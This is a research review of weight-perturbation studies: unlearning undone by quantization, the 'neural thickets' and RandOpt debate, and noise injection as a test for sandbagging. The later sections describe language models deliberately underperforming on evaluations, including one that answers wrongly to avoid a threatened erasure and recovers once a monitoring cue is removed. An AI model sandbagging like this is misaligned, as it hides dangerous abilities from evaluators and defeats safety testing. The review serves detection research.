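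Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to unlearning changing the weights too little to survive rounding. If Δ is 0.1 and unlearning moves a weight from 0.230 to 0.231, both values round to 0.2. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, found that typical changes were 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest 4-bit interval in Llama-3.1-8B. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that more than 99.9 per cent of weights round to the same 4-bit value before and after standard unlearning. With 8 bits the intervals are much narrower, and Zhang and colleagues found little recovery.

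Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. They found that the forgetting loss is sharply curved around the unlearned weights, so any disturbance as large as rounding could undo the forgetting. Adding random noise of the same size at full precision would help distinguish the two explanations, because noise doesn't return the weights to shared values. The results on the news test fit the first explanation better. After rounding, models unlearned with two of the methods scored 33.8 and 34.1 for reciting the articles word for word, almost the same as the rounded original's 34.2.

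If so, unlearning hardly changed the coarse values of the weights, which still held the knowledge, and its fine adjustments only kept that knowledge out of the answers. Compression can expose other behaviour that does not appear at full precision.

The amount of recovery depends on the test and the method. Sadhu and colleagues saw gains of only a few percentage points on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and the unlearning method in *KUDA* (2026) kept its effect after both 8-bit and 4-bit rounding. Keeping its effect after rounding doesn't prove that a method has removed the knowledge, though. Sadhu and colleagues' own method enlarges each change until it crosses a rounding boundary, so rounding can't reverse it whether or not the knowledge remains. They therefore also check whether the components that originally produced the answers still do so.

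## Random weight changes that improve a model's test scores

In *Neural Thickets* (March 2026), Gan and Isola added random noise to every weight of large language models and reported that many of the altered copies scored higher than the original on a given test. Random changes would normally be expected to make a model worse far more often than better, because training has already used a huge amount of computation to choose the weights. Rounding and pruning, which also alter the weights, usually make a model somewhat worse.

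Gan and Isola concluded that models that are better at particular tasks lie densely around a large pretrained model in weight space. In a summary for general readers, they liken the pretrained model to "a large team of hidden specialists". In October 2026, Dufour and colleagues obtained much the same gains from a model without changing its weights. Both sides agree that test scores go up but disagree about whether this shows anything about the weights.

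### How many nearby models score higher

Gan and Isola's main measure is solution density, the share of random weight perturbations that raise a model's score on a task by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here s is the score, θ the trained weights, and ε random noise of scale σ. If 80 of 1,000 perturbed copies score at least five points above the original, the density at a five-point margin is 0.08.

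One experiment tested 1,000 random perturbations of each of several Qwen2.5 models, which have from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, always with σ = 0.005. Every perturbed copy was scored on Countdown, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and the competition problems of OlympiadBench. Two-dimensional maps of the perturbations, coloured by the change in score, show that most perturbations of the small models lowered the score, while many perturbations of the large ones raised it.

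In a separate count of 500 perturbations per model, the share of copies that matched or beat the original's GSM8K score was zero for the smallest model and 64 per cent for the largest. On Countdown, the share rose from 8 to 60 per cent.

A share of 64 per cent is not far above what luck alone could produce. If perturbations didn't affect ability and merely turned about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right, roughly half would still match or beat the original. The share also depends on the original's luck, because every copy is compared with the same single score. If the original happened to miss a few questions it could easily have got right, most harmless perturbations would beat it. Larger margins are a better test, since chance alone rarely adds five points over a thousand questions. Gan and Isola found that density also grew with model size at a five-point margin.

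The zero density for the smallest model also depends on σ. Noise of 0.005 evidently broke that model, but with σ between 0.001 and 0.003, Gan and Isola raised its GSM8K score from 39.9 to 54.1 per cent by letting selected copies vote. Chen and colleagues had already found that larger models tolerate more noise before their scores collapse. At a fixed σ, the growth in density with model size therefore reflects both a greater tolerance of noise and a greater supply of better models nearby.

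### Specialists or all-round improvements

A perturbed copy that does better on Countdown might be a better model in general, or it might have gained on Countdown at the expense of other tasks. To find out, Gan and Isola scored 500 perturbations on seven tests. Four were mathematical (Countdown, GSM8K, OlympiadBench and the competition problems of MATH-500). The others were MBPP (writing short Python programs), ROCStories (putting the shuffled sentences of a story in order) and USPTO (classifying chemical reactions).

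They replaced each score with its percentile rank among the 500 copies and calculated the correlation between every pair of tests. Spectral discordance is

D = 1 − (average correlation between two different tests)

If the copies rank in the same order on every test, all the correlations are 1 and D is 0. If the rankings are uncorrelated, D is 1. D can go slightly above 1, but no higher than about 1.17, because the variance of the sum of the seven rankings can't be negative, which keeps their average correlation at −1/6 or above.

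Discordance rose steadily with model size. Individual copies ranked high on some of the seven tests and low on others. Gan and Isola also grouped the copies by their results and found, for example, copies that did well at mathematics and badly at chemistry. They interpret these results as evidence that the copies are specialists.

D doesn't fully support that conclusion. It uses percentile ranks, which omit the comparison with the original model, so it doesn't show whether a copy that gains on one test loses on the others. Chance variation in the scores also pushes correlations towards zero, and therefore D towards 1. Strong noise damages every ability at once, and some draws do more damage than others, which makes the rankings agree. As models grow, the same σ does less damage, so this agreement fades and D rises even if no copy has become a specialist. K-means, the algorithm that formed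 the groups, divides any set of points into as many groups as the user requests.

### A small network that predicts curves

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a network far simpler than a language model, trained to predict the next value of a curve from the values before it. The curves included straight lines, sine waves and square waves. The researchers gave the trained network the start of a straight line, let it continue the curve by itself, and repeated this with 1,000 perturbed copies at σ = 0.002. The result depended on the network's training data.

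- Without any training, the perturbations hardly changed the output, and none of the copies drew the line. Gan and Isola call this the needle-in-a-haystack regime. Much larger noise produced more varied curves, but still no good continuations.
- After training on all the types, different copies continued the line in different ways, each resembling a type of curve from training, and the best of them drew the line well. This is the thicket regime.
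- After training on straight lines alone, the original was already nearly perfect and no perturbation could improve it. They call this a plateau.

So variety in the training data seems to matter, and size alone does not create a thicket. The experiment also suggests that the noise may only change which type the network favors. The network trained on all the types cannot identify the type from a short stretch, and a small change to its weights tips its prediction toward one type or another. A copy that draws straight lines well may have the same skills as the original and be more likely to predict a line.

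### Guess, select and vote

To see how far random guessing could go, Gan and Isola turned it into a replacement for post-training, the training that follows pretraining and improves a model's answers. They call the method RandOpt:

1. Draw 5,000 sets of noise, with σ equal to 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003, and add each to the original weights.
2. Score every copy on the same 200 training questions.
3. Keep the 50 best copies.
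4. For each new question, let all 50 answer and return the most common answer.

The copies never communicate during the search, so it can run in parallel. A smaller search with 2,000 copies of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct took 3.2 minutes on 200 Nvidia GH200 chips and reached 70 per cent on Countdown.

The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. "Voting only" is a majority vote over 50 answers from the unperturbed model. GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning method, and Gan and Isola gave it the same amount of training computation as RandOpt.

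| Task | Original | Voting only | GRPO | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10.0 | 12.8 | 32.6 | 58.4 |
| GSM8K | 79.8 | 82.5 | 83.2 | 87.1 |
| MATH-500 | 58.6 | 60.8 | 64.6 | 68.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.5 | 21.8 | 29.0 | 39.2 |
| MBPP | 69.5 | 74.5 | 77.0 | 75.9 |
| ROCStories | 54.7 | 57.3 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| USPTO | 38.5 | 43.2 | 49.7 | 42.3 |

RandOpt answers every question 50 times and GRPO answers once, so the comparison favours RandOpt, as Gan and Isola acknowledge. The gap narrowed when they also used voting for the trained models. On Countdown with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, voting raised the scores of GRPO and two other training methods to about 79 per cent, compared with 85.0 for RandOpt.

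Voting helps because the copies' wrong answers tend to differ. Suppose each copy solves a problem 30 per cent of the time and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10 per cent of the time. Any one copy will probably be wrong, but among 50 copies the right answer should get about 15 votes and the most common wrong answer about five.

Most of RandOpt's gain comes from combining perturbed copies. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) compared the original models with single copies and groups of copies over 25 combinations of model and task. The original models averaged 41.9. The best single copies, each chosen from thousands, averaged 43.5, a gain of 1.6 points, and groups of 50 copies averaged 56.3.

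Fine-tuning can transfer part of the vote's benefit to a single model. Gan and Isola had the 50 chosen copies of the three-billion-weight model answer training questions, then fine-tuned the original model on the answers to the harder ones. The fine-tuned model scored 84.3 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 79.8 per cent for the original and 87.1 per cent for the 50 copies voting together.

### Format or reasoning

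A strict checker for GSM8K rejects a correct answer if the model omits the marker that the prompt asks for before the final number. Gan and Isola therefore separated formatting fixes from newly solved questions when they tested RandOpt on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 3,000 perturbations and 1,319 test questions. RandOpt answered 86.7 per cent of the questions correctly. This included 19.0 per cent that the original model had solved but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 per cent that it had got wrong. A further 0.7 per cent of the questions went from right to wrong.

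More than half of the improvement therefore came from better formatting. By subtraction, the original model must have scored only about 56 per cent under this checker. The table above gives it 79.8 per cent on the same test, presumably under a more lenient checker, so the formatting gain may have mattered less there.

The 12.3 per cent is harder to interpret, because it comes from comparing one answer from the original with a vote among 50 copies. A vote can correct an occasional slip in arithmetic even if no copy reasons better than the original.

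Gan and Isola define an expert as a model that does well on a benchmark, and accept that a thicket may consist of formats, personalities or styles as well as skills. For example, they perturbed an image generator and kept the copies that made the bluest pictures to get a "blue thicket". They also argue that the gains don't come from models deliberately hiding their ability, a possibility that matters for safety testing and needs separate treatment.

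### The same gains from a frozen model

Dufour and colleagues first ran Gan and Isola's code on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, and scores on the seven tasks rose by 0.7 to 25.2 points. They then made the perturbation smaller, step by step, while keeping the selection and the vote. They call the general recipe perturb-select-vote.

On Countdown, the original model scored 66.6 per cent, and adding noise to all its weights and taking a vote raised this to 90.8. Adding noise to any single layer, with all other weights unchanged, produced much of the same gain, and later layers worked best. Within the first layer, perturbing any one weight matrix recovered at least 85 per cent of the full gain. The gain was smallest for the matrices that compute an attention head's relevance scores, because converting those scores into shares of attention dampens the noise. The improvement therefore does not require a coordinated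 change across the whole network.

Their last step removed the weight noise altogether. Each member of the group is the same frozen model with a random number added to the logit of every token in the vocabulary:

logits for member i = logits + σεᵢ

The member uses the same list εᵢ at every position and for every question, and always picks the token with the highest total. This multiplies each token's probability by a fixed factor before the choice. With σ = 1, which Dufour and colleagues used for the middle-sized models, the factor typically raises or lowers the probability about 2.7 times. One member's list might slightly favour "so" over "therefore" throughout. A member whose list happened to favour GSM8K's answer marker would be more likely to get the format right on every question.

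This output-only noise is a useful control for weight-perturbation studies because it can't contain any information about the weights. On MATH-500, with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and 1,000 candidates for each method, output-only noise raised accuracy from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent, while full-weight noise raised it to 74.7 per cent. Full-weight noise came closer with 5,000 candidates, reaching 80.7 per cent.

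A fairer comparison tested the random bias and full-weight noise with 5,000 candidates each, under Gan and Isola's original settings, on four models and seven tasks. The two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of the 28 model-task combinations. The random bias was better in three, including Countdown with the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, where it led by 7.2 points. Full-weight noise was better in the other three, by 0.7 to 2.8 points, but none of these were reasoning tasks.

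Some of the 22 "indistinguishable" results have wide margins of error. For the smallest model on MATH-500, the true difference could be almost four points either way. Three of the 22 come from the chemistry test, where both methods brought the Qwen models to exactly 31.9 per cent, the score of a model that always names the most common reaction type. Those three ties give little information about whether weight noise and logit noise are equivalent, but they show that a model can match a chemistry "specialist" by always giving the same answer.

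### What voting explains, and what selection adds

Gan and Isola had included a voting baseline and found it weak. Dufour and colleagues repeated it with a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each choice of token. Their results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, under the original settings, can stand beside the earlier table:

| Task | Original | Voting only | Random bias on logits | Full-weight noise |
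|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 13.7 | 56.1 | 57.1 | 53.5 |
| GSM8K | 81.0 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| MATH-500 | 58.7 | 70.7 | 69.7 | 68.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.5 | 40.9 | 39.2 | 39.9 |
| MBPP | 59.8 | 62.4 | 63.6 | 63.0 |
| ROCStories | 54.7 | 55.0 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| USPTO | 7.0 | 7.4 | 31.9 | 31.9 |

On Countdown, voting alone raised the model's score to 56.1 per cent here, but to 12.8 per cent in Gan and Isola's version. Temperature may explain the difference, since Dufour and colleagues found that tuning it changed the result by up to 16.9 points on weaker models. Random weight guessing did not beat plain voting for this model, except on chemistry, where the winning strategy was to give the same answer nearly every time.

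Selection still matters when the original model is poor. For the 1.5-billion-weight model on Countdown, voting alone scored 24.9 per cent, full-weight noise 33.2 and the random bias 40.4. When most copies answer badly, a vote among all of them gives a bad answer, and the 200 training questions help remove the worst copies.

Selecting by training score only works if the noise stays the same from one question to the next. Ordinary sampling draws fresh randomness at every token, so a lucky run on the training questions doesn't predict performance on new ones. Dufour and colleagues prove that selection makes no difference in this case. A fixed bias, like a fixed change to the weights, stays the same across training and test questions, so a good training score can predict a good test score.

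A fixed bias also has the weakness that, unlike weight noise, it can't favour one token in one context and a different token in another. Suppose a correct answer needs token A and then token B, and the model prefers the right token each time by 0.4 logits. In Dufour and colleagues' calculation, which uses a type of noise that makes the mathematics exact, noise drawn afresh for each token produces AB 36 per cent of the time, more often than any other sequence. With a fixed bias, AB appears only 20 per cent of the time, while AA and BB appear 40 per cent of the time each, so the vote picks a wrong answer. If context-dependent changes were the main source of RandOpt's gains, logit noise should therefore have done much worse than weight noise on reasoning tasks, but it performed nearly as well or better.

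Dufour and colleagues also tried both kinds of noise together. In nine of 12 model-task pairs, using both did no better than using the better one alone, which again suggests that both act through the same mechanism.

### Perturbing a vision model

Language models reuse one output stage for every task, so a small bias there can change how the model performs on all of them. With vision models, a researcher usually keeps the pretrained weights fixed and fits a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to the network's activations for each new task. This allows a cleaner test of whether noise in the network uncovers better internal representations. If it does, a probe fitted to the perturbed network should outperform one fitted to the original.

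Dufour and colleagues tried this with DINOv3, a vision model with 6.7 billion weights. They fitted a new probe for every perturbed copy and kept the ten best copies. In a second method, they left the network and its probe unchanged and added random biases to the class scores. They also calculated a correction directly, raising the scores of classes the probe predicted too rarely and lowering those of classes it predicted too often. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points.

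| Test | Original | Noise in the network, new probes | Random bias on class scores | Direct correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, worst region | 35.1 | +1.0 | +6.2 | +3.7 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 78.9 | +0.3 | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| ImageNet, balanced | 88.4 | 0.0 | −0.2 | not applicable |

In Waterbirds, the task is to classify birds as land birds or waterbirds, and the hardest groups show birds against a misleading background. In both tests with large gains, the test pictures differ from the training pictures, so the probe predicts some classes too often. Shifting the class scores fixes that. Adding noise to the network and refitting the probes barely improved scores, even in a model about as large as OLMo.

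The experiment is good evidence against a general rule that every large pretrained network has useful variants close to it. It is less direct evidence about language models, because Dufour and colleagues had to redefine a specialist as a copy that suits a certain kind of image, and because a probe refitted to each copy may already capture whatever a small change to the network could add.

### Which claims the reanalysis tests

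Dufour and colleagues divide Gan and Isola's case into claims about density, specialism and competitiveness with ordinary training. Their experiments address the claim about competitiveness, and show that output noise, selection and voting are enough to produce RandOpt's gains in models with up to seven billion weights. The researchers add that useful structure may still exist near the pretrained weights. But RandOpt's success was a large part of the original argument, and gains that don't require such structure aren't evidence for it.

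They did not repeat the density measurement, which would mean counting, for models of increasing size, how many perturbations at σ = 0.005 beat the original on fresh questions. Their largest language model has seven billion weights, compared with 32 billion for Gan and Isola's. Their evidence that weight noise acts mainly by shifting the logits comes from σ = 0.001. The linear approximation behind that argument misses more than half of the changed top tokens at σ = 0.004, so the argument doesn't extend to 0.005.

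Perturbing one weight matrix at a time gives indirect evidence about how common improvements are near a model's original weights. For several matrices in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, between 92 and 98 per cent of the perturbed copies beat the original on the 200 Countdown training questions. Such a high rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that rare skills are stored all around the weights. It fits better with the original model scoring a little below what its abilities allow, so that almost any small change helps.

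In a separate test that added noise to all the weights, the selected copies averaged 69.7 per cent on new questions, compared with 69.4 for random copies and 67.7 for the original. The best copy led the original by 11 points on the training questions but by only 2.4 on new ones, so selection by score had mostly picked copies that had been lucky.

The specialist claim is almost untested. Dufour and colleagues did not check how copies selected for one task perform on the others. A direct test would be to calculate spectral discordance for random logit biases as well. If it were as high as for weight noise and rose with model size in the same way, we could learn nothing about the weights from the jagged profiles.

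If the good models formed one region, the best perturbations might point in similar directions. The selected directions were no more alike than random ones, with an average cosine of 0.00006. But this test could hardly have detected a shared direction. Even if one useful direction existed and every selected perturbation moved two standard deviations along it, the rest of each perturbation would be random noise in seven billion dimensions, so the cosine between two perturbations would rise by less than a billionth.

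### Looking for a single expert

Several groups have since tried to get the gains in a single model, without voting across models. This is a harder test of the thicket idea, because a real expert should perform well without 49 other models.

Zhang and colleagues looked for structure shared across good perturbations as a group, instead of comparing pairs. For each of 25 combinations of model and task, they took the 50 best of 500 perturbations, reduced each to a short list of coordinates, and split the 50 into random halves. The main directions of variation in the two halves overlapped more than chance would predict in all 25 cases, but the average directions agreed reliably in only ten.

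The first result is surprising and may not be a real effect of the scores. Picking the best tenth of a set of random draws adds at most about 3.3 bits of information to each one, spread over all the model's weights, so a short list of coordinates should capture very little of it. Running the same test on 50 perturbations chosen regardless of score would show whether the overlap comes from the scores or from something else, such as how the software generates the noise.

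The evidence is stronger for CoRP, their method for building a single model. CoRP averages the best perturbations, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and then reduces the influence of those that disagree with the average. It rescales the result to a chosen length, because averaging cancels the random parts and would otherwise shrink the step. Finally, it tests the new model on questions not used to build it, and returns the original if there is no reliable gain. The resulting models scored 50.0 on average, compared with 41.9 for the originals and 43.5 for the best single perturbations.

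Better weights exist near the originals, and a single set of them can raise the score by eight points. But CoRP finds them by combining many scored guesses into a direction, much as evolution strategies, an established search method, do. This shows that scores improve in some directions from the original weights, not that a single random guess is likely to land on an expert.

In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) tried Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores of earlier candidates to choose the next one. They searched only 64 random directions in weight space. On Countdown and GSM8K, their best single models from 200 candidates roughly matched or beat RandOpt's best from 1,000. On MATH-500, their best models scored below the original model, although they had the highest scores of any method on the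 selection questions.

When all 200 candidates from one GSM8K run were ranked by selection score, accuracy on new questions rose with that score through the lower three quarters of the ranking. The top candidates gained another eight points on the selection questions but none on the new ones. A more efficient search is also better at finding candidates that score well by chance. Using more selection questions helped reduce this problem.

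In one of ten runs with the three-billion-weight Qwen model, the search found a single copy that does look like an expert. It scored 34.5 per cent on new Countdown questions, against 15.5 for the original and an average of 19.7 across the ten runs. Later searches did not find that region again, even in the same 64 directions. If good single models exist around this model, they seem to be rare rather than densely packed.

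In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, Lžičař restricted the search further, to a few learned directions in an eight-dimensional space, for a Qwen model with seven billion weights. Across four sets of Countdown questions, the restricted search beat ordinary selection twice and lost twice. It looked stronger when Lžičař chose the winners by their test scores, which isn't possible in practice.

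Gan and Isola have also moved towards repeated training. In July 2026, MIT's *Iterative RandOpt* described a loop in which the best perturbed copies write answers, the original model is fine-tuned on those answers, and the next round adds noise to the improved model. After four rounds, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 92.9 per cent on GSM8K as a single model, while evolution strategies levelled off just below 89 per cent with the same amount of computation. The method is promising, but its fine-tuning uses gradients, so the final score no longer measures how well models near the pretrained weights perform.

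### Why some tasks have nearby experts

In November 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić offered an explanation for these gains in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*. They trained a "shift adapter", which adds one fixed vector per layer to the model's activations, the same for every input. Averaged over 17 tasks and 18 models, it reached 74.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.0 per cent for the unadapted models. This matched a standard fine-tuning method with about a hundred times as many adjustable numbers. They conclude that a pretrained model already has most of the ability these tasks need, and that adding a constant vector at each layer is enough to bring it out.

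Dufour and colleagues' random bias is also a constant push, applied at the end of the network. A push in an earlier layer can affect two questions differently, even though the added vector is the same, because later layers combine it with the input.

On this account, a random weight change improves a model's score when it happens to push the model's activations into the right region. Gröger and colleagues measured the size of that region for nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language, by stretching and rotating each trained vector and checking how much of the gain remained. They then drew 300 random perturbations, kept the 20 that scored best on one set of examples, and counted how many of those still beat the original model on another set.

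The search found at least one surviving expert in 17 per cent of cases in the quarter with the widest regions, and in none of the cases in the quarter with the narrowest. Within the eight models where it found any, the size of the region and the number of experts had a rank correlation of 0.43. In the other ten models, it found none for any of the nine behaviours.

When the search was repeated on GSM8K, experts survived in 12 of the 18 models. Averaged over all the models, only 20 per cent of the selected copies, which were the best of 300, still beat the original on the second set of questions. If these copies had been no better or worse than the original, about half should have beaten it by chance.

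## Weight noise as a test for concealed ability

Gan and Isola added random noise to a model's weights to look for better versions of it. More than a year earlier, safety researchers had started using the same kind of noise to look for abilities that a model has but doesn't show in tests. Companies and governments test models for dangerous abilities, such as knowledge that would help someone make a weapon, before deciding how to release them and with what safeguards. A model that scores below its true ability on such a test will look safer than it is.

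Sandbagging is strategic underperformance on an evaluation. Sometimes the developer causes it by prompting or training the model to do badly, but a model can also do it uninstructed because of something in its situation. Tice, Kreer and colleagues proposed a simple test for both cases in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024, presented at NeurIPS 2025). They add noise to the model's weights and see whether its score goes up.

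### Breaking the habit before the skill

A model that is concealing its ability must pick up the cue to do badly and then give a worse answer than it could. Tice and colleagues reasoned that noise will sometimes disrupt this extra behaviour while leaving the skill partly intact, so the score should rise before it falls as more noise is added. If a model is already doing its best, noise can only disrupt the skill, so the score should only fall.

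The procedure is as follows:

1. Score the model on a test with its weights unchanged.
2. Add random noise to the weights with σ = 0.0001 and score the model again. Repeat with fresh noise at every σ up to 0.01, in steps of 0.0001. The models they tested became incoherent beyond that.
3. Run the whole sweep five times, which gives 500 perturbed copies.
4. Divide the best score of any copy by the score of the unchanged model. This is the improvement ratio.

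Some of the experiments perturbed only the linear layers, by adding the product of two thin random matrices to each weight matrix. This is faster than adding ordinary noise, and it gave about the same curve in a check on one model.

The tested models had from about four billion to 120 billion weights. Most were told in the prompt to do badly. The Llama and Mistral models, for example, were told to get about three quarters of their multiple-choice answers wrong. Two others were password-locked, meaning that fine-tuning had taught them to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. The password lets a researcher confirm that the ability is still there.

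Mistral Large, the 120-billion-weight model, was instructed to do its best on school mathematics problems. Before reaching each problem, it read files that included a note in which the developers threatened to cancel its release and erase its knowledge of arithmetic if it scored above 5 per cent on the subject. In the control version, they threatened to cancel the release if it scored below 95 per cent.

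### What the noise did

The improvement ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for ordinary models and between 1.18 and 10.29 for underperforming ones. The underperforming version had the higher ratio in all 24 combinations of model and test. The table shows some of these results. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, and AI2 is a set of school science questions. For the password-locked models, "ordinary" means that the prompt included the password.

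| Model | Test | Ordinary | Underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | WMDP | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | GSM8K | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Phi-3-medium, prompted | AI2 | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted | MMLU | 1.03 | 1.56 |
| Mistral-7B, password-locked | WMDP | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek-7B, password-locked | GSM8K | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, developer's note | GSM8K | 1.08 | 1.52 |

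The highest ratio, 10.29, means that Phi-3-medium scored below 10 per cent before the noise, because a score can't exceed 100 per cent. Random guessing on a four-option test gets 25 per cent, so Phi-3-medium must have been steering away from the right answers. Even noise that only made it guess at random would have given a ratio above 2.5.

Tice and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of model apart from the ratio alone. It was right in 96.2 per cent of tests, each on a model it had not seen in training. They argue that an evaluator therefore doesn't need to compare a model with an honest version of itself, which wouldn't exist in a real audit.

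That figure comes from data in which half the cases were underperforming. If only 10 models in 1,000 concealed an ability, and the classifier were right 96 per cent of the time on both kinds of model, it would flag about 10 concealing models and about 40 others. About four out of five alarms would then be false.

With the note that discouraged high scores, Mistral Large solved 66.6 per cent of 30 problems, while two of its perturbed copies solved all 30. The unperturbed model's written reasoning often mentioned the threshold as grounds for answering wrongly, but the reasoning of those two copies never mentioned the note's incentives.

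This shows that the model could solve the problems, but perhaps not that the noise removed a motive. The noise may only have made the copies less responsive to a distracting document. Even without noise, the model went back to full performance when Tice and colleagues deleted a phrase in the instructions saying that someone was monitoring the answers. Anyone who read the model's reasoning would also have caught the underperformance without perturbing the weights.

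### How much the best of 500 copies owes to luck

The improvement ratio uses the highest of 500 scores, and the highest of many scores is partly luck. Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly in the long run, and noise doesn't change this. On a test of 100 questions, its score has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 4.9 points. The highest of 500 independent scores is usually about three standard deviations above the average. The best copy would therefore score about 75, and the ratio would be about 1.25 even though the model's ability hadn't changed.

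The same luck produces a larger ratio when the model starts from a lower score:

| Long-run accuracy | Typical best of 500 scores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 1.25 |
| 25% | 39% | about 1.55 |
| 10% | 20% | about 2.0 |

This is awkward for a test that people will mostly want to run on models with suspiciously low scores.

The measured ratios for ordinary models were well below 1.25 because the 500 perturbed copies are far from independent trials. Every copy answers the same questions, and a small change to the weights leaves most answers unchanged. Copies with a lot of noise are too damaged to score highest. Suppose 90 of 100 answers never change, 55 of them right and 35 wrong, and noise turns the other ten into coin flips. The average score is still 60, but the best of 500 copies will get 64 or 65, which gives a ratio of 1.07 or 1.08. In three combinations of model and test, the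 ordinary model's ratio was exactly 1.000 in every repetition, which would almost never happen with independent trials.

The similarity between copies depends on the model, the test and σ, so an evaluator can't apply a standard correction for chance. It may also differ between the two kinds of model, since one that picks wrong answers haphazardly probably varies more from copy to copy than one that gives its best answer each time. Tice and colleagues attribute the classifier's false alarms on Llama-3-8B, whose ordinary version had the ratio of 1.14, to having too few questions.

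Luck can't explain most of their results, though. If a copy of Mistral Large had a two-thirds chance of solving each problem, its chance of solving all 30 would be about 1 in 190,000, yet two copies did. Their smallest ratios are weaker evidence, because a ratio of 1.18, taken alone, could come from an honest model on a short test.

They also report that the best score kept rising as they tried more sets of noise at one σ, up to 100. Adding more sets can't lower the best score, so some of that rise would occur in any model whose noisy copies score differently.

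The evaluator could remove most of the problem by picking the best copy on one set of questions and scoring it on another. A copy that was merely lucky would fall back to about 60, much as the best perturbed copy of OLMo did on Countdown.

### Repeating the test on other models

A trainee on ARENA, a course in AI safety research, tried the method on a small scale in *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*. The test used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, 350 GSM8K questions, ten sets of noise and five values of σ. Only some sets of noise brought the underperforming model's score back up. With some sets, a small amount of noise lowered the score and a larger amount of the same noise raised it.

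The model usually underperformed by skipping its reasoning and writing down a number. Accuracy across the perturbed copies closely tracked how often they wrote out their reasoning, so the noise seems to have worked mostly by getting the model to do this again. Some cases were subtler, such as a solution with a single early mistake, and it was unclear whether these were deliberate.

Underperformance can be just as shallow on multiple-choice tests. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) covers models with seven to nine billion weights that were told to do badly. A model that identified the right answers and avoided them should score below chance, as Phi-3-medium did, but these models didn't. Llama instead favoured one position, choosing option E 21.1 percentage points more often than before. A model that does this may not be working out the right answer at all.

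That matters for the noise test because noise can shift a preference for one letter without changing what the model knows. Output-only noise could do the same.

In 2025, Fabien Roger, one of Tice's co-authors, tried using noise to extract secrets from models, adding it to the activations instead of the weights. The noise clearly helped when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was told to answer arithmetic questions like a toddler who always makes mistakes and had to answer immediately. When the model could reason first, the gain was moderate. On 32 problems, noise didn't help a password-locked mathematics model when it always chose its most probable token. With random sampling, the best of 100 sets of noise gave a small gain. Roger then retrained the model on its best noisy answers, but this didn't help.

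*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) also used activation noise, on models trained to keep a fact secret. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed an encoded instruction, and one tailored its advice to the user's gender but denied knowing it. A smaller language model read the output and tried to guess the secret. Noise was "largely ineffective". The small gains came from perturbed models writing less coherent text, which sometimes contained a giveaway such as a gendered emoji, or ignoring the question and giving a hint.

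In two of the three cases, the guesser did far better when the researchers wrote the first words of the model's reply and let it continue, succeeding more than 90 per cent of the time. Adding noise to this approach helped with the secret word, the hardest case. The experiment doesn't test Tice's claim directly, because these models were hiding a fact rather than a skill, but it does test the underlying idea that noise disrupts concealment before anything else.

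### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The most careful test so far is in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute. They tested two password-locked models, code-named Cedar and Oak, both made from Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. Each underperformed on some tasks but not others. The researchers used the low-rank version of the noise, after checking that it reproduced the earlier results on models prompted to do badly. On those prompted models, the best score with noise was typically about twice the original.

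The effect nearly vanished on Cedar and Oak. The improvement ratio averaged 1.094 on the tasks where the models underperformed, with a spread of 0.116, and 1.038 on the tasks where they performed well, with a spread of 0.076. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018) but of little practical use. If the spreads are standard deviations and the ratios are roughly normal, a random task from the first group would have a higher ratio than a random task from the second about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ.

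Cedar's ratio was higher on some individual tasks, reaching 1.25 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions. But scores also rose, usually by somewhat less, when the prompt contained the password and the model was not concealing its ability.

The researchers then compared each ratio with how far the model had fallen below the original Llama on the same task. The correlation was 0.74, and the trend was about the same with and without the password. Oak, for example, scored about eight points below the original Llama on part of BIG-Bench Hard with or without the password, apparently as a side effect of its fine-tuning. Noise raised its score there, although nobody had trained it to underperform on that test. The noise test responded to lost performance of any kind, so it shows, in the researchers' words, "where a model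 underperforms but not why".

One result in the method's favour is that it also worked on tasks with many steps, where one might expect noise to ruin performance. Adding noise improved Oak's play at tic-tac-toe, where it had been underperforming, but not its score on MMLU, where it had not.

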